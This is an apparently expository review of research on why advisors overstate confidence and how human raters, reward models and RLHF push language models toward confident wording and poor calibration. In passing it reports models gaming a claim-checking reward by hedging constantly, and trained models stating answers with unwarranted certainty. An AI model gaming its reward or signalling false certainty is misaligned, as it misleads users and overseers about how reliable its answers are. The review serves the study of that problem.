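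Having an audience explained only a small part of the overconfidence. The correlation Van Zant reports implies that advisors claimed about three percentage points more confidence than people predicting in private, while participants overall claimed 28 points more than their accuracy justified. The penalty was also hard to notice, because the program's choices varied as much as real customers' would, and lowering a typical claim by about 14 points improved the chance of the next sale by only about 11%. Among advisors who received the clearest signs of punishment, Van Zant could not tell whether the extra overconfidence persisted.

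Van Zant concluded from four experiments and a survey of professional advisors that advisors deliberately express more confidence than they have when they expect others to judge their competence and stand to gain from looking competent. Gaertig and Simmons likewise suggest that some advisors exaggerate their confidence because they think admitting uncertainty will count against them. But listeners in their experiments were happy with a stated probability, which shows that this belief is partly mistaken.

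Some advisors may believe their own exaggerated claims. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, report that people deceive themselves into higher confidence when they can profit from persuading others, and that this confidence makes them more persuasive. Van Zant found no sign that self-deception explained the advisors' exaggeration. The two experiments used different tasks, so both explanations may be right in different settings. Asking an advisor for an honest opinion may help if the advisor knows the claim is inflated, but not if the advisor believes it.

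Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely measure this kind of exaggeration because they don't know what an advisor privately believes, but the harm is easier to see. Van Zant cites research in which financial advisors' overconfidence led to excessive trading and risk, and lawyers' overoptimistic forecasts encouraged clients to pursue costly lawsuits.

### What a mistake costs a confident witness

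In two experiments on testimony, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*) found that confident witnesses seemed more credible than unconfident ones when there was no evidence of error. But a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken point, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible.

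Suppose two witnesses are certain that a man left a building at nine. One is also certain that his car was blue, while the other is unsure of the color. If the car turns out to be green, jurors learn that the first witness can be certain and wrong. The second witness's doubt was justified, which gives jurors a reason to believe her about the time.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun extended this account in 2008. In Sah and colleagues' summary, people assume that a speaker is calibrated until they get evidence otherwise. "Calibrated" here means only that the speaker is confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is looser than the usual sense. This "presumption of calibration" makes the same prediction as the confidence heuristic when listeners never learn the outcome, but a different one when they do.

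*Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, argues that it can be reasonable to believe a confident speaker because expressing confidence commits the speaker to the message, as a money-back guarantee commits a shop to its goods. A speaker who proves unreliable loses something, perhaps reputation, and this gives listeners a reason to accept the message. The argument depends on listeners being able to discover mistakes and hold them against the speaker. When nobody will discover an advisor's mistakes, the advisor's confidence gives listeners very little reason to accept the advice.

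### Free, costly and missing feedback

Sah and colleagues tested how much overconfidence hurts advisors when their accuracy is easy, costly or impossible to check. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs that showed them from the shoulders up. Participants assigned probabilities to ten-pound ranges, received one piece of advice (for example, that the advisor was 65% confident in a certain range), and could then revise their estimates. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100. The researchers told participants that the advisors had seen full-length photographs, which gave them a reason to consider the advice.

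Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Two were confident, averaging 95% confidence, and two were hesitant, averaging 30%. One advisor of each kind was right about all of the first five photographs, and the other was wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight each time and later rated their advisor's credibility from 1 to 5. The confident advisor scored higher than the hesitant one when both had been right (4.00 to 3.67) and lower when both had been wrong (2.23 to 2.84).

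When participants could see the outcomes, their ratings gave advisors a reason to be honest. Confidence raised an advisor's rating by 0.33 points when he was right and lowered it by 0.61 when he was wrong, so an advisor who cared only about credibility should have sounded confident only if he expected to be right more than about 65% of the time. The Brier score gives a similar threshold, 62.5%, for someone choosing between saying 95% and saying 30%. The comparison is rough because participants rated advisors after a run of five answers rather than after each one.

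In the second study, 377 people did the same task with five photographs. Some learned each time whether the advisor had been right, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up one of their prize-draw tickets. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted in full).

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor | Did confidence make a significant difference? | Did accuracy? |
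|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No | Yes |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| For one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes | No |

When feedback was free, participants moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisors and 53% towards inaccurate ones. Without feedback, they followed good and bad advice about equally (77% and 79%) and relied on confidence instead.

Participants who had no feedback rated the confident advisor's credibility at 3.54 out of 5, compared with 4.41 from participants who had seen a confident advisor get everything right. Yet the participants without feedback moved almost all the way to the confident advisor's estimate. This may have been sensible, since they had little else to go on. Still, asking listeners how much they trust an advisor could greatly understate how much they rely on the advice.

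The option to pay for feedback helped less than it might have, since participants bought it only about 22% of the time. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the advisor sounded unsure, compared with 0.63 times when the advisor sounded confident. Whether the advisor was right made no difference to how often they bought it. Confidence therefore made people more likely to follow advice and less likely to check it.

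Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisors had about twice the influence of hesitant ones (0.83 compared with 0.42). Among people who did buy it, confidence made no difference (0.67 and 0.68). Buying feedback may not have caused this change, because participants chose whether to buy it, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Raters who can look things up but lose time by doing so are in a similar position. If they too check only the answers that sound unsure, they will catch a larger share of the errors in hedged answers than in confident ones.

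### Mild exaggeration is harder to catch

Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks turned out and still tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Sah and colleagues offer several explanations. The students did not have to predict the stocks themselves and did not seem to have money at stake, so they had less reason to pay attention. The two advisors also always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and they were right about 18 of the 24. The overconfident advisor came closer to the truth on each of those 18, so a student who judged the stocks one at a time would have seen him do better on three out of four.

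The studies also differed in how much the advisor exaggerated. Price and Stone's overconfident advisor added about 15 points to the moderate advisor's probabilities. Sah and colleagues' bad advisor was 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. A well-calibrated advisor who was 95% sure each time would do that about three times in ten million.

An advisor who is right 70% of the time is more than five million times as likely to answer exactly 14 of 20 questions correctly as one who is right 99% of the time. If an advisor with that record had claimed 99% accuracy, a listener who kept count would know that the claim was false. But the record is only about 1.8 times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 80%, so it is hardly any evidence against a claim of 80%. Feedback can quickly expose a large exaggeration, but one of ten percentage points can go undetected for dozens of answers.

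### Five conditions for correction

Feedback can correct a listener's choice of advisor only if she learns the outcome soon enough to affect her next choice, can trace it to the advisor's claim, and remembers it accurately. If she misses the outcome when it happens, she needs an easy way to look it up. Weather forecasting meets these conditions well, and Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire there. They contrast it with the predictions of political candidates and management consultants, which are often too vague, too conditional or too slow to come true for anyone to check.

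Suppose Advisors A and B are surveyors who are each right about 70% of the walls they inspect. A always claims 70% confidence, and B always claims 99%. A homeowner asks them both what caused her damp wall, and both blame a leaking gutter. She hires B to repair it because she likes his certainty, but the gutter isn't the cause. The table shows how B can still get her next job if a single condition fails.

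| What she needs | How it fails | Why she hires B again |
|---|---|---|
| To see the outcome | She sells the house before the damp comes back. | As far as she knows, B was right. |
| To see it soon | The damp comes back three years later. | By then she has already hired B for her next house. |
| To trace it to B's advice | She replaced a window at the same time. | She blames the window. |
| To remember it | A year later, she remembers how sure B was but has forgotten the repair that failed. | She thinks his record is better than it is. |
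| To look it up cheaply | She missed the outcome herself, and would have to telephone a dozen of B's old clients to learn his record. | She goes by his manner instead. |

Even when people see the outcomes, they can misremember how often an advisor was right. Students in Price and Stone's study tended to credit the bolder advisor with more correct calls than he had made. Advisors can also make their claims harder to check. Moore and Bazerman point out that Joe Biden took less risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by promising a specific rate of economic growth.

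Leong and Zaki, two Stanford psychologists, recommend tabulating and publishing advisors' performance so that people don't have to rely on hearsay and general impressions. This would reduce the need to remember past results and the effort of looking them up, but it can't make slow outcomes arrive sooner or vague promises checkable. The published record would also need to include how confident each advisor had been. With only a count of correct answers, A and B would look equally good, at about seven walls out of ten. The homeowner would need a record of their claims to see that B had been just as sure about the three walls he got wrong.

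## What raters and reward models prefer in AI answers

A rater comparing two AI answers sees only the texts, with no record of the system's past claims. Her choices are easier to study than most people's choices of advisor because several organisations have published the comparisons they collected for training. Researchers have counted how often the winning and losing answers express doubt, and have tested raters and reward models on answers rewritten to sound more or less sure. In these studies, raters tend to penalise expressions of doubt but not to reward emphatic certainty, and most newer reward models penalise doubt more heavily than an older one did.

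### Doubt in chosen and rejected answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched for hedges and strengtheners in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a public reward model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, although the researchers had suspected that raters favoured them. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so about 47% of the texts with hedges were chosen.

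In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. The three figures don't fit on a single scale, however, since the first two imply a gap closer to 17% between plain and hedged texts. Each figure probably comes from a different set of questions.

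These small differences also can't show why raters rejected the hedged texts, because nobody matched the texts for correctness. Language models are wrong more often when they hedge, so a rater who ignored tone would still reject more hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. A rater who compared one of each, picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise picked at random would choose the hedged answer about 40% of the time. The disadvantage for hedged texts in the four datasets was smaller than that, so in principle the data could contain no bias against hedging. But this assumes that raters can recognise the right answer, and often they can't.

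Comparing two answers can show whether a rater prefers confidence or doubt only if one answer expresses more doubt than the other. About 95% of the texts in the four datasets contained no hedge. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which tests how people react to hedged, neutral and definitive versions of the same AI answer, also reports that language models left out words such as "might" and "possibly" by default. Most raters therefore never choose between a confident answer and a hedged one.

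Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for differences that raters had a chance to judge. Their program converted each pair of answers into numbers and found 32 recurring differences between the answers, which a language model then described. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the two answers were equally long. The table gives the results related to doubt.

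| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in win rate | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Reddit | Gave a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
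| Community Alignment (also about values) | Made the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 point | 12% |

Zhou and colleagues also searched HH-RLHF, among other datasets, and found a much smaller gap between chosen and rejected texts. Part of the reason may be that this row combines honest doubt with dodging the question. "I'm not sure, what do you think?" does both, and a rater could reasonably dislike the second half. The PRISM raters disliked both dogmatic and evasive answers, which does not look like a general preference for certainty.

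Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and programming, from this analysis. Raters therefore had fewer chances to reject a hedged answer for being wrong, but the analysis provides little evidence about questions of fact. The results are also correlations, so raters may have chosen answers for some other feature. Movva and colleagues point out that a model in training can still learn a feature that correlates with winning, whether or not it caused the win.

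### Changing the wording and checking the facts

To separate tone from correctness, researchers have to vary the tone and then check the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave some models a hidden instruction to be authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew the subject very well, and others an instruction to be cautious and uncertain, as if they were unfamiliar with it. Two more instructions were to use very simple or very complex language.

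One group of raters marked the answers for errors, and another group scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
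| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found half as many faulty answers among the cautious ones as among the assertive ones, but raters reported about three times as many. For every 100 faulty answers the researchers found, raters reported about 57 when the model was cautious, 21 when it had no instruction and 9 when it was assertive. Raters may not have flagged the same answers as the researchers, so they could have caught even fewer real errors than these figures suggest.

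The raters' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p for each pair of answers, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error. In Sah and colleagues' study, participants checked confident advisors less often than hesitant ones.

Raters also seemed to let their overall impression of an answer affect which errors they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different question. Raters correctly gave these answers low marks for relevance, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, even though switching the question doesn't make an answer's statements false. If raters judge this way, asking them to score accuracy separately won't fully remove the influence of tone.

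Some of the raters' dislike of caution was deserved. Under the cautious instruction, models refused 24% of reasonable requests, up from 3.5%, and Hosking and colleagues had to leave refusals out of the comparison. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin, followed by instructions for making ordinary gin. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The experiment shows that an assertive tone hides errors from raters, but it doesn't show how raters would judge an answer that was cautious in the right places and otherwise complete.

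Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, while assertive ones scored only slightly higher than answers written with no instruction. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern. Across all the answers, raters' scores for quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but for the second score raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers ought to persuade. Factual errors had little effect on the quality scores, much less than refusals did. The correlation also varied between models. Answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2's answers of the same quality, so raters can think well of an answer that doesn't sound very confident.

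Two studies from 2026 examine how an AI system's certainty changes people's beliefs, though neither asked people to choose between answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions using AI advice that was either correct or wrong and was stated with high or low certainty. Both factors had small effects on people's confidence in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher when the AI system's certainty was high, but only about a seventh of a point higher when its advice was correct.

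*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people judged an AI's work more accurately when its reports were hedged. People read exchanges in which a helper gave instructions for a puzzle and an AI worker reported placing the pieces, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the worker had got it right. The average rating was 77.6 for generic reports, 56.1 for hedged ones, and 53.7 when people could see the board. The worker had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in these puzzles. Hedges also helped people tell right placements from wrong ones about as well as seeing the board did.

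In a smaller, exploratory group, the worker hedged whenever a measure of its own uncertainty passed a threshold. Ratings fell to 61.5, but people did not get correspondingly better at spotting the mistakes. A hedge makes people believe any claim less, but it seems to help them only when the claim is likely to be wrong. A rater who marks down hedged answers may therefore be using good evidence when the system hedges the claims that are likely to be wrong.

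### How reward models score doubt

Reward models are easier to test than raters because a researcher can have them score the same answer in several wordings. Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAssistant's reward model questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with 30 common ways of beginning an answer. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

This ordering roughly matches the raters' choices, but the size of the gaps doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 points means a rater would prefer the plain statement to the hedge 99.7% of the time, but raters in the training data chose plain texts over hedged ones only 9% more often. Part of this mismatch may come from the test, which used responses that stopped at phrases such as "I think it's", before any answer. A reward model's scores for fragments unlike its training data may mean very little.

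Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added confidence scores to the answers in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that pairs a better and a worse answer to each question. The scores were on a scale from 0 to 10, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two answers were identical apart from the score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one from its pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer the low one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

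The scores were random, so they contained no information about the answers. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely include such scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this habit from raters' reactions to numbers. They may have extended a more general preference for confident-sounding language, but the experiment didn't test where the habit came from.

The most thorough measurements come from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They set out how a good reward model should rank four kinds of answer to a question whose answer is known, where r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one and U means that the answer expresses uncertainty:

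r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A direct correct answer should be rated highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order. If a direct answer counts as a claim of 100% and a hedged one as a claim of 60%, the four answers score 0, 0.16, 0.36 and 1. The order holds for any hedge above 50%. The biggest gap is between the two wrong answers, so it is most important that a reward model rates the hedged wrong answer above the direct one.

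Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The other four, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI, were recent and near the top of a public leaderboard. Fein and colleagues worded the direct answers as "The answer is" and the hedged ones as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

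The reward models usually scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged one, when they should have done the reverse. The three Skywork models scored the hedged answer higher between 1% and 24% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. The AllenAI model did so less than 30% of the time on three of the question sets and 63% of the time on the fourth, the only result above 50%. The older OpenAssistant model did so between 27% and 39% of the time, which is still a bias against hedges, but a much milder one than its scores for unfinished answers had suggested.

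The reward models also scored a correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer included the hedge, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model at the top of the leaderboard scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

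The Skywork reward models favoured direct answers even on questions they judged poorly, where favouring hedges would make sense. When they failed to pick out the correct answer, they still scored its direct version above its hedged version at least 79% of the time.

In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled each correct answer with low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how closely the preferred label tracked the model's ability to identify the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The best model reached 0.35 and the OpenAssistant model 0.001. The researchers could remove nearly all of the penalty for hedged correct answers by altering the reward models' internal representations, so the penalty seems separable from the ability to judge answers well.

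These tests use only one hedge, of the type listeners penalize in human advisors, such as "I am not sure." A reward model might penalize "there is a 70% chance" less. The questions also have definite answers, and people most expect certainty on such questions. Three of the four recent models share a training method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Not every training signal favours certainty. A judge that checks claims one by one has little reason to mark down a vague claim that can't be shown to be false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, had to guard against models that exploited this by hedging constantly. It allows a number of hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe", that grows with the length of the description, then cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce it by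 about 39%. The penalty only counts words, so it applies whether or not the doubt was justified.

### Length and formatting

Besides hedges, raters respond to other features of an answer that have little to do with accuracy. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attribute this partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

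Length has the best-documented influence. Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave higher scores to longer answers until the answers became repetitive. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference modelling, concluded that length mattered more than Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. But formatting also has its own effect. On LMArena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, Movva and colleagues found that answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often than equally long answers without them.

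Public leaderboards turn such votes into rankings, so a model can climb by formatting its answers well. Some leaderboards therefore offer "style control", which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b) + g × (style of a − style of b))))

Here "style" might be the length of the answer or the amount of bold type, and g is the advantage that style brings, as determined from the votes. Suppose a model wins 55% of its contests against a rival, a lead of 0.20 points, and style accounts for 0.19 points of that lead. Its style-controlled lead is then 0.01, and the formula predicts that it would win only about 50% of contests in which both models used the same style.

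*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes on Compar:IA, a French site that works in a similar way. When the analysis included only formatting, bold type was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 55%. The figure fell to 11.0% when the analysis also accounted for length and language, so those two factors explained about half of the apparent advantage.

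Readability added little once the analysis included length, which counts somewhat against the idea that raters reward easy reading. But perhaps nearly all of the models in these contests write clearly enough that raters see little difference in readability.

Correcting for formatting changed the French rankings only slightly. They agreed a little better with LMArena's rankings and a little worse with tests of what the models can do, but none of these changes was statistically decisive. Correcting for style may also remove real merit, because headings can help readers find what they need. And it accounts only for measured features. The version tested in *WorldPM* covers length and Markdown, so any advantage from sounding sure would remain.

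Developers have tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and some seem to have overcorrected. For each school mathematics problem, Fein and colleagues prepared a concise correct solution averaging 171 words, a wordy version of it averaging 477, and an incorrect solution of about 184. A reward model should prefer the wordy version to the incorrect solution as often as it prefers the concise one, since both are correct. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct solution first, and its average penalty for hedging.

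| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Ranked concise correct solution first | Ranked wordy correct solution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 9.4 points | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 75.2% | 67.7% |

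The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, so most of its success with wordy solutions must have come from a preference for length. The four newer models had learned to recognise correct solutions, but they did 7.5 to 25 points worse with wordy ones. Fein and colleagues link this drop to the curated data that developers used to remove the preference for long answers.

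The reward models seem to penalize hedging for the doubt it expresses, since a dislike of extra words can't explain the penalty. In these tests, the newer models lose at least 22.6 points when an answer includes a seven-word hedge, and at most 25 points when it includes about 300 words of extra explanation. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

The five reward models responded to other irrelevant features. They tended to give slightly higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models, with correlations averaging about 0.1 and reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them. Fein and colleagues also found that when the user suggested a wrong answer to questions a reward model had otherwise answered correctly, the reward models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Their method for removing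 the bias against hedges solved neither problem.

### Advice that people like and advice that helps

Even if raters judged polish fairly, they might still prefer advice that doesn't help them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, compared the advice people liked with the advice that made them more accurate. They had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, then let them ask for advice and revise their answers. The advice was based on Wikipedia evidence and came in eight styles, with five claims for each.

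The "Oracle" style just stated the key evidence. "Scaffold Explanation" gave step-by-step reasoning, and "Socratic Questioning" used questions about what was missing. "Alternative Framing" surrounded the evidence with related details intended to distract. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, this explanation stated that Daniel Rutherford had "called nitrogen noxious air" that year, then described how the gas does not support breathing or burning. "Triggering Distrust" inserted absurdities, such as noble gases that maintain a "high-class stature".

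Participants were right about 56% of the claims before advice and 72% afterwards. The Scaffold Explanation style raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and Triggering Distrust raised it by 18. The Oracle style also raised accuracy substantially, and Sabouri and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it or Scaffold Explanation helped most. Socratic Questioning did not improve accuracy.

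Participants preferred Alternative Framing to every other style. It raised accuracy by about 10 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. The Oracle style finished in the middle of the ranking. Participants said they liked advice that was short, straightforward and quick to use, and they disliked styles that answered with questions. They became more confident after advice in every style, including the styles that did not make them more accurate.

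If people in this study really preferred less helpful advice, they did so under better conditions than most raters have. They learned immediately after each claim whether they had judged it correctly, and they rated each style after five claims in a row. But over five claims, a participant could hardly have noticed the difference between a style that raises accuracy by 22 points, or about one more correct judgment in five, and a style that raises it by 10 points, or about one more in ten.

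The study also showed each claim in only one style, so some of the gaps in accuracy may reflect which claims were easier to correct. Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They wrote most of the advice by hand, so the results don't show how people would rate the same styles in advice written by a language model. The ranking of styles by helpfulness is therefore uncertain. But the reasons participants gave for their preferences were mostly about speed and ease, which people can judge without knowing whether the advice is right.

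## From a small rater preference to an overconfident model

In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues searched, raters chose hedged answers only slightly less often than plain ones. A model that copied those choices in proportion would go on hedging almost as much as before. RLHF instead trains a model to produce whatever scores highest, so a small lead in score can be enough for one style of answer to crowd out another.

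### How training enlarges a small preference

RLHF pays a model for high scores and charges it for drifting from its starting version, at a price set by β. The ideal balance between the two has an exact formula. For each possible answer,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward model's score and ∝ means "in proportion to", because the results need rescaling to add up to 100%.

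A case with only two answers shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a model can reply to a question with or without a hedge, and the plain reply scores higher. Moving probability from the hedged reply to the plain one raises the average score at a rate equal to the gap between their scores. It also raises the penalty for changing the model, at a rate of β times the shift in log odds so far. The penalty's rate starts at zero, so moving probability is a net gain until the two rates are equal. At that point the log odds have shifted by the score gap divided by β, so training has multiplied the odds of a plain reply by exp(gap/β).

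One way to read the 9% difference that Zhou and colleagues found is that raters choose the plain reply 54.5% of the time and the hedged one 45.5%. On that reading, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the plain reply a lead of ln(54.5/45.5), or 0.18 points. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a plain reply by exp(1.8), about 6. A model that hedged half of its answers before training would then hedge about 14% of them.

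| β | Odds of a plain reply multiply by | Hedged answers, starting from 50% | Hedged answers, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45.5% | 17.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 41.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 28.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 37 | 2.6% | 0.7% |

When β is 1, a model that starts out hedging 50% of the time ends up hedging 45.5% of the time, as often as raters chose the hedge. At lower values of β, the model exaggerates their preference. These figures describe the theoretical end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it. But the example uses the raters' own preference, and reward models often penalise hedges more heavily than raters do.

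The same arithmetic amplifies good preferences. If raters pick a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, the correct answer gets 1.1 points more reward, and at a β of 0.1 training multiplies its odds by about 59,000. But this only helps on questions where the model has some chance of producing the correct answer. If it doesn't know the capital of Mauritania, it can't get more reward by being right, but it can still get a little more by dropping "I'm not sure". The reward for sounding confident is therefore least offset by the reward for being correct on the questions where the listener most needs to know that the model is unsure.

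### When the rater knows who was right

An obvious remedy is to tell raters the outcome before they choose. Suppose Advisor A always claims 70% confidence and Advisor B always claims 99%, but they answer each question identically and are right 70% of the time. For each question, the rater looks up the correct answer and prefers the advisor with the better Brier score on that question.

The rater picks B when both are right and A when both are wrong. B therefore wins seven out of ten comparisons, even though A has the better average and the rater judged every question correctly.

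A choice records who won but not by how much. Over ten questions, B's Brier scores are better than A's by a total of 0.63 on the seven it wins and worse by a total of 1.47 on the other three. A reward model trained on these choices gets only seven wins and three losses, so it scores B's style 0.85 points higher. With β at 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of B's style by about 4,800.

Other numbers give the same result. If two advisors give the same answer, the more confident one scores better whenever that answer is right, so it wins most comparisons as long as the answers are right more than half the time. A claim of 100% confidence therefore beats every lower claim, whether the advisor is right 51% or 99% of the time. If the answers are right less than half the time, the least confident claim wins instead. Giving raters more expertise, or more time to look things up, would help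 them reject wrong answers, but it would not teach a model to state 70% confidence when it is right 70% of the time.

### Models before and after training

Researchers measure a model's confidence either from what it writes, such as a hedge or a percentage, or from the probability it assigns internally to its answer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), an essay on why AI models make confident false claims, shows how much the two measures can differ. A model that assigns probabilities of around 70% to its answers on 50 questions, and gets 35 right, is perfectly calibrated internally. But if it answers every question with "The answer is X", its wording gives users no sign that 15 of the answers are wrong.

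Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of three GPT-3 models: the original, trained only to predict text, one that OpenAI had also trained to imitate good answers, and one that had gone through RLHF. They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 models before and after further training. When asked to answer exam questions and show how certain they were, the models without RLHF used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models used more strengtheners.

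The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because the reversal appeared only at the RLHF stage. But it still compares finished products, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Among the nine public chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the smallest LLaMA-2 model and a lightweight version of Claude were exceptions to the pattern and still used more hedges than strengtheners.

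Leng and colleagues instead asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They tested two models, each before and after training on preferences. The ratings were spread across the scale before this training but clustered near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues then ran RLHF themselves on two models and tested them on six sets of questions. Accuracy generally rose, but calibration got worse. When they first corrected the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores and trained again, calibration was better than after ordinary RLHF and accuracy was at least comparable. This is the most direct evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence, because the researchers changed the reward model and the overconfidence fell. However, the evidence concerns the confidence scores that models give on request, not the tone of their ordinary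 answers.

More recent models show a similar decline in calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google with their versions from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It measured expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so zero is perfect. Confidence was taken from the models' internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The average error rose from 0.06 before post-training to 0.19 after it, and to 0.22 when the questions were also formatted as a chat. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same steps.

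Post-training combines imitation of good answers with several kinds of reward, so we can't tell from these results how much of the overconfidence came from raters. Some of it was present before post-training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models at that stage to state a percentage for each answer option, their average calibration error was already 0.39, compared with 0.61 after post-training. Even before post-training, the models gave too much credence to the three wrong options among the four on each question.

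### What supervised training does differently

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three training methods by using each to continue training the same small Qwen3 model on the same data. The model had already gone through reinforcement learning. One version learned to imitate correct answers (supervised training). Another used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

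The researchers measured internal confidence on seven tests. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability it gave to "Yes".

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 |
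| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

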